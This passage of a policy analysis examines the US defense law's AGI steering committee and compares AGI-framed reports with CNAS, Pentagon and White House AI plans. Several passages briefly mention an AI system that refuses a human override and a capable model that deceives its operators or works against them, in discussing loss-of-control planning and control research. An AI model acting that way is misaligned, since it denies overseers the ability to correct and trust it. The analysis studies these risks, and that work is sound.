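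Congress defined "innovation ecosystem" in the section but not AGI. For AI in general, it used a 2018 definition that matches the one it had given NSCAI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) took its explanation of AGI from IBM, which describes AI that can match or exceed people at any task. Rounds had required only "most cognitive tasks." The difference could matter to the committee because a system might do most office work before it can do all of it, and the members have no legal test for deciding which of these is AGI.

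The meaning of "more advanced than any existing" systems also changes as AI improves. If the members compare systems with the AI of December 2025, they can write rules for models that companies released during 2026. If they use the AI that exists on the day they meet, their policy would cover only systems that nobody has built yet. The term "general purpose", by contrast, may be too broad, since it could cover the chatbots that Pentagon staff already use.

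### Who sits on the committee and when it reports

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The law names 11 other members: the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau; the undersecretaries for purchasing, research, intelligence and the budget; and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add representatives from elsewhere in the department.

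These people can change budgets and give orders, which is an advantage over a panel of outside experts. But they have very little spare time, and none of the named positions is for an AI scientist or a company developing frontier models. SCSP's proposed steering committee would have consisted of technologists. The 2025 list also omits the undersecretary for policy, who helps decide whether autonomous weapons meet the department's rules.

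The secretary had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on December 31, 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) calculated in *The NDAA*, an analysis for a legal research institute, that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own.

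### Progress in 2026

Senator Jim Banks, who co-chaired the 2020 task force as a House member, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on March 3, 2026 with questions for the committee and asked for a briefing within 60 days. The letter is in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

Banks wanted the committee to estimate how far behind China was, learn what Chinese officials thought about AGI, and study how China might sabotage American AI projects. He asked whether the United States could detect advanced AI in secret Chinese data centers, perhaps from their electricity use, cooling or chip shipments. He also asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that one side would gain a lasting lead, and how the United States would know if China was close to that. The dispute over *Superintelligence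 Strategy* depends on some of the same questions.

In 2020 Banks put his name to a report that almost took for granted that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. In the 2026 letter, he treated this as a question for the Pentagon to investigate. His reasons included experts' predictions that AI might soon match people at many tasks, and the surprise DeepSeek had caused the year before. That surprise would have justified better intelligence on Chinese AI whether or not AGI was near.

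There is little public evidence that the committee has started work. The law makes the chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, a member. On May 14, six weeks after the deadline, he testified to a House subcommittee about the Pentagon's use of AI. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentioned neither the committee nor AGI. It was mostly about getting existing AI to more people. The department's platform for commercial AI had more than 1.2 million users, who had deployed over 60,000 AI agents.

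Basumallik and colleagues found no public material by June 30 showing whether the committee existed or had met. They did not consider this alarming in itself, because the law does not require the department to announce either. No announcement appears to have followed by early December, less than two months before the report is due. The members could be meeting in private, but Congress and the public cannot tell whether the work is going slowly or has not begun.

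On November 13 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump directed that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced in federal usage. According to the announcement in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which uses the Defense Department's secondary name, existing programs, contracts and partnerships would continue without interruption. Judged by policy tool, target and scale, nothing had changed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that outside experts were still asking for basic information about the office.

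The White House also has its own Super Intelligence Force, and Trump named four officials to lead it in October. One of them, Emil Michael, runs the directorate that contains the renamed office. The Force has no authority from Congress, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). That may not matter much if the President listens to it. The Force also gives officials another place to settle questions that Congress assigned to the committee.

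### A new job or another committee

Congress had tried something similar in the fiscal 2021 defense law, which allowed the secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs among its members. NSCAI had asked for a body of this kind. The committee was to plan the department's investments in new technology and assess what adversaries were doing. Several duties in the 2025 law resemble those or the duties of the Pentagon's AI offices.

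| Duty of the AI Futures Steering Committee | Closest earlier arrangement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Write a policy for AI more advanced than any existing system, up to AGI | None; earlier rules dealt with AI the department was developing or using | New |
| Forecast technologies that could lead to AGI | Emerging-technology committee | Retargeted |
| Assess adversaries' AI, including any pursuit of AGI | Emerging-technology committee | Retargeted |
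| Analyze the effects of advanced AI on future commanders | Work on military uses by the JAIC and CDAO | Retargeted |
| Write a strategy for adopting and overseeing AI | CDAO and its responsible-AI staff | Carried over |
| Develop defenses against adversaries' advanced AI | NSCAI's call for AI-enabled defenses | Retargeted |

Five of the six duties have a precedent if retargeted duties are included, but only one does otherwise. The one new duty is a real addition because Congress ordered a policy for systems that may not exist until after the committee has closed, whereas a military department usually writes rules for a technology after it starts buying it.

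That policy could also fill a gap in the same law. Section 1533 set up a separate team to create a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The team has until June 2027 to write the method and until January 2028 to assess the major systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year. But as Basumallik and colleagues noted, the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people. A model that 40 analysts use to plan cyberattacks would not count as a major system, and the steering committee is the obvious body to decide what rules should apply to it.

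The mandate is weakest on loss of control. The committee must assess whether humans can override AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls," and propose guardrails that preserve human decisions "to the extent practical." That is useful for a system that accepts an override. Mitre had asked the Senate for a contingency plan in case a system does not, but the law requires no such plan for American AI. Banks did not mention the possibility of a system not accepting an override in his letter either. Like SCSP's memo, the law and the letter describe threats that come mainly from adversaries.

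A committee like this can easily lapse. The Pentagon's older Responsible AI Working Council, which coordinates the department's safeguards, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the staff who organized its meetings were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. In February 2026, only 3 of the staff's 10 authorized positions were filled, and in April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, took these figures from a GAO report published in October.

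The new committee has more senior members and a deadline in law, but even less support. Its leaders may also disagree with part of the assignment. In January 2026 Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." An official who accepts that judgment could submit the report Congress requires and postpone the harder questions about guardrails. Basumallik and colleagues thought Congress could prevent this with letters, hearings and requests for briefings, especially in the 11 months between the report and the committee's end, when the committee has no further deliverables.

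Some of the AGI reports' recommendations became firmer law in provisions that do not depend on AGI. SCSP had asked the National Security Agency to help protect advanced American models from espionage, and section 6601 requires the agency's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Section 1513 requires security standards for AI that the Pentagon buys and rules to make contractors follow them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers both sections. Contractors that ignore the security rules could lose business, whereas the Pentagon would face at most a difficult hearing for ignoring the AGI committee's advice.

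## Recent plans that do not rest on AGI

Two plans from 2025, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report on preparing for AI risks and the White House's AI Action Plan, cover similar topics to the AGI reports without using the term "AGI". They can therefore serve as a comparison group. If they include the same measures as the AGI reports, then recommending those measures does not require believing that AGI is coming.

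The comparison can't show that AGI had no influence on the reports that discuss it, since two people can give the same advice for different reasons. A measure that appears only in the AGI reports may depend on AGI, but other authors may have left it out because of its cost or politics.

Each plan has an earlier counterpart. CNAS published a national AI plan in December 2019, and the Pentagon published a summary of its AI strategy in February 2019. Donald Trump was president when all four documents appeared, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain the differences within each pair.

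### The think tank's plan of 2019

CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019) makes 25 recommendations, according to the count Paul Scharre of CNAS gave at its launch (transcribed in CNAS's *U.S. AI Strategy Event*). None of them involves AGI. The largest is to raise federal spending on AI research and development to $25 billion a year by fiscal year 2025, about five times the 2020 level.

CNAS pointed out that the whole Manhattan Project cost $23 billion in 2018 dollars. One year of the proposed budget would therefore have exceeded the cost of the project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) later used as a model for reaching AGI. Neither named a sum. In the foreword, Robert Work, vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), urged the country to respond to AI as it had to the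 space race, a comparison that his commission rejected in 2021. AI advice therefore included very large budgets and comparisons with famous national projects before it included AGI.

CNAS also proposed more visas for skilled workers, including a student visa tied to ten years of AI work in the United States. It wanted cheaper computing for researchers, help for American chip factories to update their equipment, and controls on chipmaking machines, agreed with allies. It thought controls on the chips themselves should be "rare and targeted." The government's October 2022 controls went well beyond that.

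Some worries in the 2019 plan resemble those in the AGI reports. CNAS warned that AI systems might behave unexpectedly, and that competitors might take shortcuts on safety in a race to develop the technology first. It recommended a permanent "horizon scanning" effort, in which officials and outside experts would look for surprising advances abroad. It also supported research on making AI systems explainable.

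The White House had told agencies to prioritize AI without setting budget targets, and CNAS warned that some might relabel existing projects as AI. Agencies and think tanks could have the same incentive to label old proposals "AGI" if the term attracts money or attention.

### The 2025 report on AI risks

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers made nine recommendations for managing the risks of AI. They deliberately left out innovation and adoption, so the lack of recommendations on visas, chip factories and a research budget does not show that CNAS had lost interest in those subjects. Only about three of the 25 recommendations from 2019 reappear.

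The text never uses the term AGI, and other CNAS writers have criticized the attention AGI gets. But Egan and colleagues share some of the concerns in the AGI reports. They mention loss of control as a danger and quote Sam Altman's 2015 warning that AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Most of their evidence is about how fast AI is improving. GPT-4, released in 2023, could complete software tasks that take people about five minutes, while in 2025 GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people more than two hours. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Taking these results seriously does not require a view on whether AI will ever match people at most tasks.

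| Recommendation in 2025 | Closest CNAS recommendation in 2019 | Label | Counterpart in the AGI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A well-funded federal center for testing AI | Subcommittee on AI standards and measurement | Retargeted | Gladstone's observatory |
| 2. More information from AI developers | None | New | Gladstone's mandatory safeguards, in part |
| 3. Interagency group on AI and national security | Horizon-scanning meetings | Retargeted | Gladstone's working groups |
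| 4. Contingency plans for AI risks | None | New | Gladstone's and RAND's contingency plans |
| 5. Regular reports to Congress | Horizon-scanning reports | Retargeted | None |
| 6. Common policies with allies | Common norms with allies | Retargeted | Gladstone's and SCSP's international proposals |
| 7. Closer links among those who would respond to an incident | None | New | Gladstone's warning system, in part |
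| 8. A board to investigate AI incidents | None | New | None |
| 9. Talks on incident response, including with rivals | None | New | *Superintelligence Strategy*'s talks with rivals |

Seven of the nine recommendations have at least a partial counterpart in the AGI reports, and five have a full one. Four of the nine (44 percent) have a precedent in CNAS's own 2019 plan, or five (56 percent) if NSCAI's proposed security dialogue with China counts as a precedent for the ninth. The share with a precedent was 60 percent for SCSP's AGI memo and 50 percent for Gladstone's plan by the lenient measure. These differences are not meaningful with so few recommendations, but they give no sign that plans that leave out AGI stay closer to older advice.

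Several of the new proposals are modeled on cybersecurity bodies. The interagency group would resemble the Cyber Response Group, which has coordinated federal policy on serious cyber threats since 2016. The investigative board would build on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Those members worked part-time and could not force companies to disclose information, so Egan and colleagues wanted the AI board to have full-time members and subpoena power.

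The Commerce Department set up the testing center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Egan and colleagues wanted Congress to give it $59.2 million a year, enough for 100 staff, outside contracts and computing. Its funding in fiscal year 2025 was between $10 million and $20 million. The request would be a large increase, but it is far less than the $25 billion that CNAS requested for research in 2019.

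The case for contingency planning depends on AI improving faster than the government can make rules. A federal regulation often takes two or three years. In the 180 days between Trump's order for an AI plan and the plan's delivery, the length of software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. Egan and colleagues therefore wanted officials to work out in advance which legal powers they could use in each scenario. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had no published plan of this kind.

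Egan and colleagues wanted the government to prepare a plan for requiring companies to share information and test models before release, in case voluntary cooperation failed, while Gladstone wanted binding safeguards from the beginning. Gladstone's stronger belief in AGI could explain the difference, but so could the reports' dates. Gladstone reported to the Biden administration, which had already ordered developers to share information about powerful models. The Trump administration had canceled that order by the time CNAS published its report.

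### The Pentagon in 2018 and the White House in 2025

Patrick Shanahan, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018, and the Department of Defense issued an unclassified summary on February 12, 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the summary, the department described AI as a set of tools for tasks such as analyzing images, predicting when an aircraft part will fail and automating office work. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would select projects, share data and software, and help the armed services expand successful projects.

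The AI Action Plan of July 2025 applies to the whole government. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) point out in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* that the plan lists actions for agencies to consider and does not bind them. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* counts more than 90 actions, while Akin Gump counted more than 100. The table therefore compares subjects instead of calculating a precedent share. It uses the plan's text from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

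| Subject | Pentagon, 2018 | White House, 2025 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Training for all ranks; easier hiring of specialists | Training for Pentagon staff; AI programs at senior military colleges | Carried over |
| Computing | Shared cloud services, data and tools | Classified computing; priority access to commercial computing in an emergency | Scaled up |
| Chips | None | Domestic manufacturing; tighter export controls | New in this pair |
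| Testing | Research on how to test and verify AI | A virtual proving ground; better methods of evaluation | Carried over |
| Adoption | Projects in maintenance, decision support and office work | A list of tasks to automate first | Carried over |
| Security | Cybersecurity for the Pentagon's own systems | Help for AI companies against hackers and insiders | Retargeted |
| Understanding AI | Research on explainable AI | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Carried over, except control |
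| Weapons risks from AI models | None | Evaluations of frontier models | New |

The chip recommendations are new only in comparison with the Pentagon's strategy, which covered a single department. CNAS called for chip factories and controls on chipmaking equipment in 2019, and NSCAI did the same in 2021. The White House went further by proposing to check where exported AI chips are and to control the component systems of chipmaking machines as well as the machines.

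Several of the plan's computing proposals resemble those in the AGI reports. The White House wanted the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies that would give it priority in a national emergency. The USCC's "DX" rating would also have put the government ahead of other customers, but for the purpose of building AGI. The White House also proposed opening federal land to data centers and shortening environmental reviews, and SCSP had suggested a military base for its AGI cluster for similar reasons. An administration that expected heavy demand for AI, but not AGI, would have good reason to make all of these proposals.

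Protecting AI companies is a larger change from 2018, when the Pentagon dealt with commercial developers mainly as partners and suppliers. In 2025 the White House wanted defense, intelligence and homeland security officials to help AI companies guard against foreign hackers and disloyal employees. It also wanted security standards to help military and intelligence data centers withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. SCSP asked for similar protection for AGI developers, but the case for protection does not depend on AGI, because existing models were already valuable enough to steal by 2025.

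The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* does not rest on AGI, but its introduction still describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and promises that winning it will bring a new era of prosperity and security. The White House also wrote that the uses of AI ultimately create economic growth, and it identified slow adoption by large organizations as the main obstacle. This emphasis on adoption is closer to the Pentagon's thinking in 2018 than to the USCC's proposal to acquire one decisive system.

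### Weapons tests and research on control

The White House proposed that CAISI and other agencies evaluate frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Its stated reason is that American models lead the world, so foreign adversaries will probably soon have any dangerous abilities found in them. This would be a good reason even if AI stopped well short of AGI, because a model with just one dangerous skill could help a terrorist.

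The evaluations would take place in partnership with developers, and the White House did not propose to block a release if a model failed. It was stricter about biology, requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. This safeguard would work whether a terrorist had learned the method from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

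The plan also includes a research program on interpretability, control and robustness, which DARPA would lead with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output. Among AI safety researchers, control usually means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is working against its operators. The White House did not define the term or mention that possibility. It argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, also highlights this argument.

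The Pentagon made nearly the same argument for explainable AI in 2018, when it wrote that users who understood a system's outputs could trust the system appropriately and manage it well. It promised research to make AI less prone to accidents and unexpected behavior, including "emergent effects" when systems interact. It also said it was committed to "near- and long-term AI safety," but did not explain what it meant by long-term safety, which many researchers then associated with much more advanced AI.

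The 2025 plan's justification is incomplete for someone worried about AGI. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) credits the plan with identifying some aspects of the "black box" problem, but criticizes it for ignoring how AGI and superintelligence could make the problem worse. A program meant to help officers trust a targeting system might not address deception by a very capable model. The research could still be useful for both purposes, since an explanation of a model's behavior helps whether the model has made a mistake or is hiding something.

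Even so, the White House plan includes more of the work that people worried about AGI usually want than SCSP's AGI memo or the USCC's AGI recommendation does. Neither of those proposed testing American models or researching how to control them. Whether a document is framed around AGI therefore does not determine whether it recommends this work.

### Comparing the Action Plan with an AGI memo

The table compares the 15 recommendations in SCSP's memo with the plan that the new administration published six months later, to show which ones also appear in a plan that does not rest on AGI. A match is clear if the plan proposes a similar tool for a similar purpose, and loose if it includes only part of the recommendation or has a different target.

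| SCSP's recommendations | Clear match in the Action Plan | Loose match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with an NSCAI precedent | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Six without one | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The four clear matches in the first row concern limiting the spread of advanced AI, cooperation with allies, theft and research security. The loose matches include export controls, because SCSP wanted to restrict code and training data while the White House focused on chips and chipmaking equipment. Overall, the plan has clear counterparts to 5 of the 15 recommendations (33 percent), or 11 (73 percent) if loose matches are included.

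Of the six newer items, only the position on open models clearly matches something SCSP had requested. The White House decided to encourage open models because companies and researchers can adapt them and because American ones might become a world standard. Gladstone had treated open models mainly as a danger.

The plan has no counterpart to the steering committee, the infrastructure bank for AGI or the options for attacking hostile AGI systems, and no Manhattan-style program to acquire AGI. These recommendations are more likely than protection against theft to depend on AGI, although the bank could finance ordinary data centers just as well. The attack options could also be missing because a government might want to keep them secret.

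### Avoided words and borrowed ideas

The comparison assumes that authors who leave out AGI are not thinking about it, which may be wrong. The White House does not appear to have clearly explained in public why its plan omits the term. Egan and colleagues were writing for an administration that disliked what it saw as speculative fears and heavy regulation. They repeatedly quoted Trump's call for "smart rules" and presented risk management as a way to protect American leadership. Someone who privately expected AGI would have had good reason to write the same way.

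Comparing reports by whether they mention AGI can mislead if some writers expect AGI but don't say so. In an invented example, suppose all ten reports that discuss AGI recommend testing models for weapons risks, and eight of ten reports that avoid the term do too. The difference appears to be 20 percentage points. But if five of the reports that avoid the term were written by people who expected AGI, and all five recommended testing, then only three of the other five did, or 60 percent. The difference between reports by people who expected AGI and reports by people who did not is then 40 points.

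Ideas also pass from one group of reports to the other. The White House asked for public comments before it wrote the plan and received more than 10,000, according to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. In their comments, OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies trying to build extremely capable AI, supported voluntary information sharing with the government. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) asked for regular assessments of biological and cyber risks by the AI Safety Institute, the office that became CAISI. The plan gives CAISI a similar job. The group's request may not have influenced the plan, because the institute had made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and officials could have just continued its work.

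Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, published after the White House released its plan, described many of the plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. If so, authors with very different expectations may have chosen from the same familiar proposals. The two 2025 plans are also not independent, because Egan and colleagues wrote theirs partly to fill gaps in the White House's. The plans' agreement on evaluating frontier models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be.

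The documents from 2018 and 2019 avoid part of this problem because they were published years before the AGI reports, so none of their content came from those reports. They already included explainable AI, better testing, controls on chipmaking equipment, protection against theft and a warning about unsafe races. They did not include evaluations of whether commercial models could help someone build a weapon. For these evaluations, it is hardest to separate the influence of AGI from that of ordinary progress, because models that could give expert help with virology appeared in the same few years as the AGI reports.

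## Four explanations for recurring recommendations

Many recommendations in the AGI reports also appear in older reports, and in plans from the same years that never mention AGI. There are at least four possible explanations. Institutions may relabel proposals they already had, repeat advice because nobody followed it, or choose measures that would help whether or not AGI arrives. Or AI itself may have changed enough to call for new advice, whatever people call it.

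One report can contain examples of all four. But each explanation predicts that different recommendations will survive or change, so the history of particular proposals can provide evidence against it.

### Relabeling: solutions that look for problems

Cohen, March and Olsen argued in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972) that organizations often start with a solution and then look for a problem it could solve. They described "organized anarchies," which have unclear goals, methods that their own members don't understand, and participants who come and go. They thought almost any organization behaves like this part of the time.

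In the garbage can model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision flow through an organization largely independently of one another. An occasion, such as a budget or a contract, is the garbage can. People throw in whatever problems and solutions they have at the time, and the outcome depends on what ends up in the can together. A solution can exist before anyone needs it because it is "somebody's product." For example, when a payroll office has trouble with payroll, somebody is already selling computers and looking for offices that might want one.

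Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten decisions and 20 problems. In each of 20 periods, the program assigns each problem and each decision maker to the decision that seems closest to completion. A decision is complete when the effort spent on it matches what its problems require. In the hardest version, the problems require 66 units of effort and the decision makers can supply exactly 66, so they can solve everything only if they waste none.

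The simulation is the weaker part of the theory. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran it and found that the simulated people moved together, unlike the fluid participants in the written theory. One likely reason is that they all follow the same rule, so those with the same options tend to choose the same decision. Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that the critics' attempt to rescue the theory was alien to its spirit. The claim that solutions often come before problems doesn't depend on the simulation.

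The political scientist John Kingdon adapted the theory to government in 1984. According to Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026), Kingdon described three streams: problems that officials recognize, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens briefly and a proposal can reach the government's agenda. A crisis can open the window, and so can "policy entrepreneurs," people who look for chances to advance a proposal.

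The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* includes passages in which Kingdon compared the community of specialists to the "primeval soup" in which life began. Specialists circulate ideas at lunches, in papers and at hearings, often for years. Their stock of ideas changes more through recombining old ideas than through adding new ones. Kingdon also thought people develop solutions partly out of self-interest, for example to keep a job or enlarge an office.

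Much of the advice on AI fits this description. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended long government contracts for an AGI program, and in 2025 it recommended long purchase commitments for biotechnology. It also made nearly the same case for racing to a quantum computer as it had for racing to AGI. Such advice can be sincere, since someone who has long believed that the government needs more technologists will see AGI as another reason to hire them.

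If relabeling were the whole explanation, an institution's proposals would stay the same while its reasons changed. A reversal in Eric Schmidt's advice is evidence against this. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which he chaired, wanted a large American lead in chips. Four years later, he and his co-authors warned that a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke an attack. Relabeling also does not easily explain the six items in the AGI memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) that have no counterpart in NSCAI's work.

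Almost any proposal recombines older ideas, so a defender of Kingdon would show little by describing those six items that way, for example by calling one an infrastructure bank applied to AGI. Signé reports a similar criticism, that Kingdon's framework is flexible enough to describe nearly any case and is therefore hard to test. A stricter test for the AI reports would be to find when each institution first made a given proposal. Relabeling is plausible if the institution made the proposal before it took an interest in AGI.

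### Critics of the AGI framing

Some critics argue that the prospect of AGI gives old proposals a new justification and also helps the wrong proposals win. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the power of large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because such an abstract and absolute goal takes priority over everything else. Companies can use it to justify spending on data centers, and governments can use it as an excuse to ignore the effects of AI already in use.

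The institute's historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration hoped for new military capabilities, feared that Japan would dominate AI, and saw commercial potential. The program spent $1 billion and failed by its own standards. This is good evidence that fear of a foreign rival can win support for an expensive AI project. It also suggests that the term AGI isn't essential, because officials won support for this project before the term was in fashion.

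AI Now also connects warnings about existential risk with increasingly aggressive export controls. The timing doesn't fit this link well, since the government had greatly expanded its chip controls before ChatGPT appeared.

Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech focused on national security in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania. He compared talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world and pointed to the incentives behind such talk. He wrote that defense contractors and procurement offices can sell weapons by warning that China or Russia will win the race, and that established AI companies can benefit from safety rules that hinder new competitors. He saw a precedent in cybersecurity, where talk of catastrophic cyberwar drew attention away from the far more common problem of espionage.

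Lindsay also criticized a book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie. In his reading, they predict that AI will both determine world order and destabilize it, and that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence although machines will kill with great precision. He argued that such predictions can justify any policy, because in logic anything follows from a contradiction. The predictions don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could stabilize some relationships and upset others. But the AGI reports do reach opposite conclusions from the same prospect. The USCC wanted to race, while two RAND researchers wanted the country to be able to survive losing a race.

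Lindsay thought several problems deserved more attention, including overconfidence in automated systems, long wars that AI fails to win, officers who can no longer think without AI, and a financial crisis if investments in AI disappoint. Better testing and training would help with the overconfidence. NSCAI emphasized both in 2021, but SCSP left both out of its AGI memo. His complaint that AGI crowds out practical work therefore fits these two documents well.

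The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a commentary with a similar complaint in July 2025. It dismisses AGI as a term that may matter to industry insiders but not to the main questions of AI policy, and calls for careful, evidence-based plans for using AI. It also suggests that AI companies' alarming predictions end up bringing them more users, data and revenue.

If AGI talk mainly served these companies, the reports built on it would propose money and light regulation for them. The USCC's recommendation and SCSP's memo largely do, but Gladstone's plan proposes licenses, liability rules and limits on computing power. Large companies could afford a license more easily than small ones, as Lindsay's argument implies, but a limit on computing power would restrict the largest companies most. The White House also offered AI companies federal land and faster environmental reviews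 without mentioning AGI.

The critics are less convincing about the technology itself. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) relied on a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers could still expect a different method to succeed soon, because the question was about scaling and not about timing. The survey also predates a great deal of progress. In July 2026, for example, an AI model settled a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Lindsay put the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero, but he meant a single system that exceeds people in every area. An AI system could fall well short of that and still transform warfare.

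Salvaggio's criticism of the term is stronger. He traces how the meaning of AGI kept changing in a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. At first it meant a system that does basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. By the end it meant systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. When the meaning shifts like this, officials who agree that "AGI is coming" may not agree on what to prepare for.

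### Unfinished business: advice that nobody followed

Institutions also repeat recommendations when a problem remains unsolved. Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), for example, examines 12 reports on intelligence and terrorism published before the September 11 attacks, most of whose advice led to no action. Six of the reports dealt only with intelligence and the others covered subjects such as law enforcement, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, but all 12 recommended intelligence reforms. Of their 340 recommendations on intelligence, 94 were about coordination among agencies and 56 about setting priorities. Nine reports recommended using human spies more aggressively, and only one recommended less emphasis on them.

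Groups with different assignments kept finding the same weaknesses because the weaknesses were still there. Finding them didn't require a new technology or a fashionable term. Zegart warned, however, that adoption is an imperfect measure of reform. Some proposals are unrealistic and others look shortsighted later, so a recommendation that nobody carried out may have been a bad one. Governments also occasionally set up commissions to delay a decision.

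Work that builds on Kingdon's theory helps explain why advice can stay popular without becoming policy. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues that separates getting a proposal onto the agenda from getting it adopted. Party politics and veto power matter more for adoption. For example, one commission after another can recommend a digital service academy without Congress approving it.

If unfinished business explains the repetition, proposals should persist until someone carries them out and then disappear.

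| Recommendation | What happened | Later advice | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital service academy | Congress did not create it | SCSP repeated it | Yes |
| White House technology council | No administration created it | SCSP proposed a smaller team | Yes |
| Subsidies for chip factories | Congress paid for them in 2022 | *Superintelligence Strategy* and the White House still wanted more domestic chipmaking | No |
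| Controls on chipmaking equipment | In force by 2023, with help from allies | The White House wanted tighter ones | No |
| AGI Manhattan Project | Congress did not create it | The USCC left it off its public list a year later | No |

The two chip cases are debatable. Factories take years to build and foreign buyers find ways around controls, so the government could pass the laws and still have work to do. But if almost any policy counts as unfinished, the explanation becomes as hard to test as recombination. The AGI program is a clearer exception because the USCC stopped publicly recommending it even though nobody had carried it out.

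Unfinished business also doesn't explain the new recommendations. No earlier commission had asked for options to attack a hostile AGI, so SCSP wasn't repeating ignored advice when it asked for them.

### Robust advice and the case for planning

Advisers who can't predict AI's progress have good reason to recommend measures that would help in many possible futures. This reasoning is also the best answer to critics of the AGI framing, because it doesn't require defining AGI or forecasting its arrival.

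The Federation of American Scientists argued for early planning in its January 2026 report on a forum at the US Capitol the previous September. About 80 people attended from government, industry, universities and other organizations. Some expected AGI within the decade, others expected it in ten or 20 years, and some considered the idea too incoherent or distant to deserve officials' attention. They still broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning, since the dangers could emerge quickly once AI systems became more general and worked more independently.

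The federation listed six policy options:

- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, with signs to watch for;
- government capacity to test AI and set safety standards;
- war games and plans for emergencies;
- regular exchange of information with AI companies;
- an office to coordinate work on AI risks, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center;
- closer coordination with allies.

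The proposed definitions avoid much of the dispute over the term AGI. For instance, officials could watch for a system that automates a large part of research and development, without deciding whether it counts as AGI. War games could also examine some of the ordinary problems Lindsay describes, such as commanders who trust an automated system too much.

The participants took AGI seriously but were not enthusiastic about a crash program. They noted that the Manhattan Project depended on secrecy, central control and government dominance, while AI research is largely open, international and private. Several also thought companies were driving the race more than governments were. On this point, the participants were therefore closer to AI Now than to the USCC.

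CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary published in December, accepts most of the criticism. It acknowledges that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it, but argues that officials should prepare for the worst outcomes anyway. Just over four months earlier, CNAS had published the commentary arguing that AI policy should move past the term.

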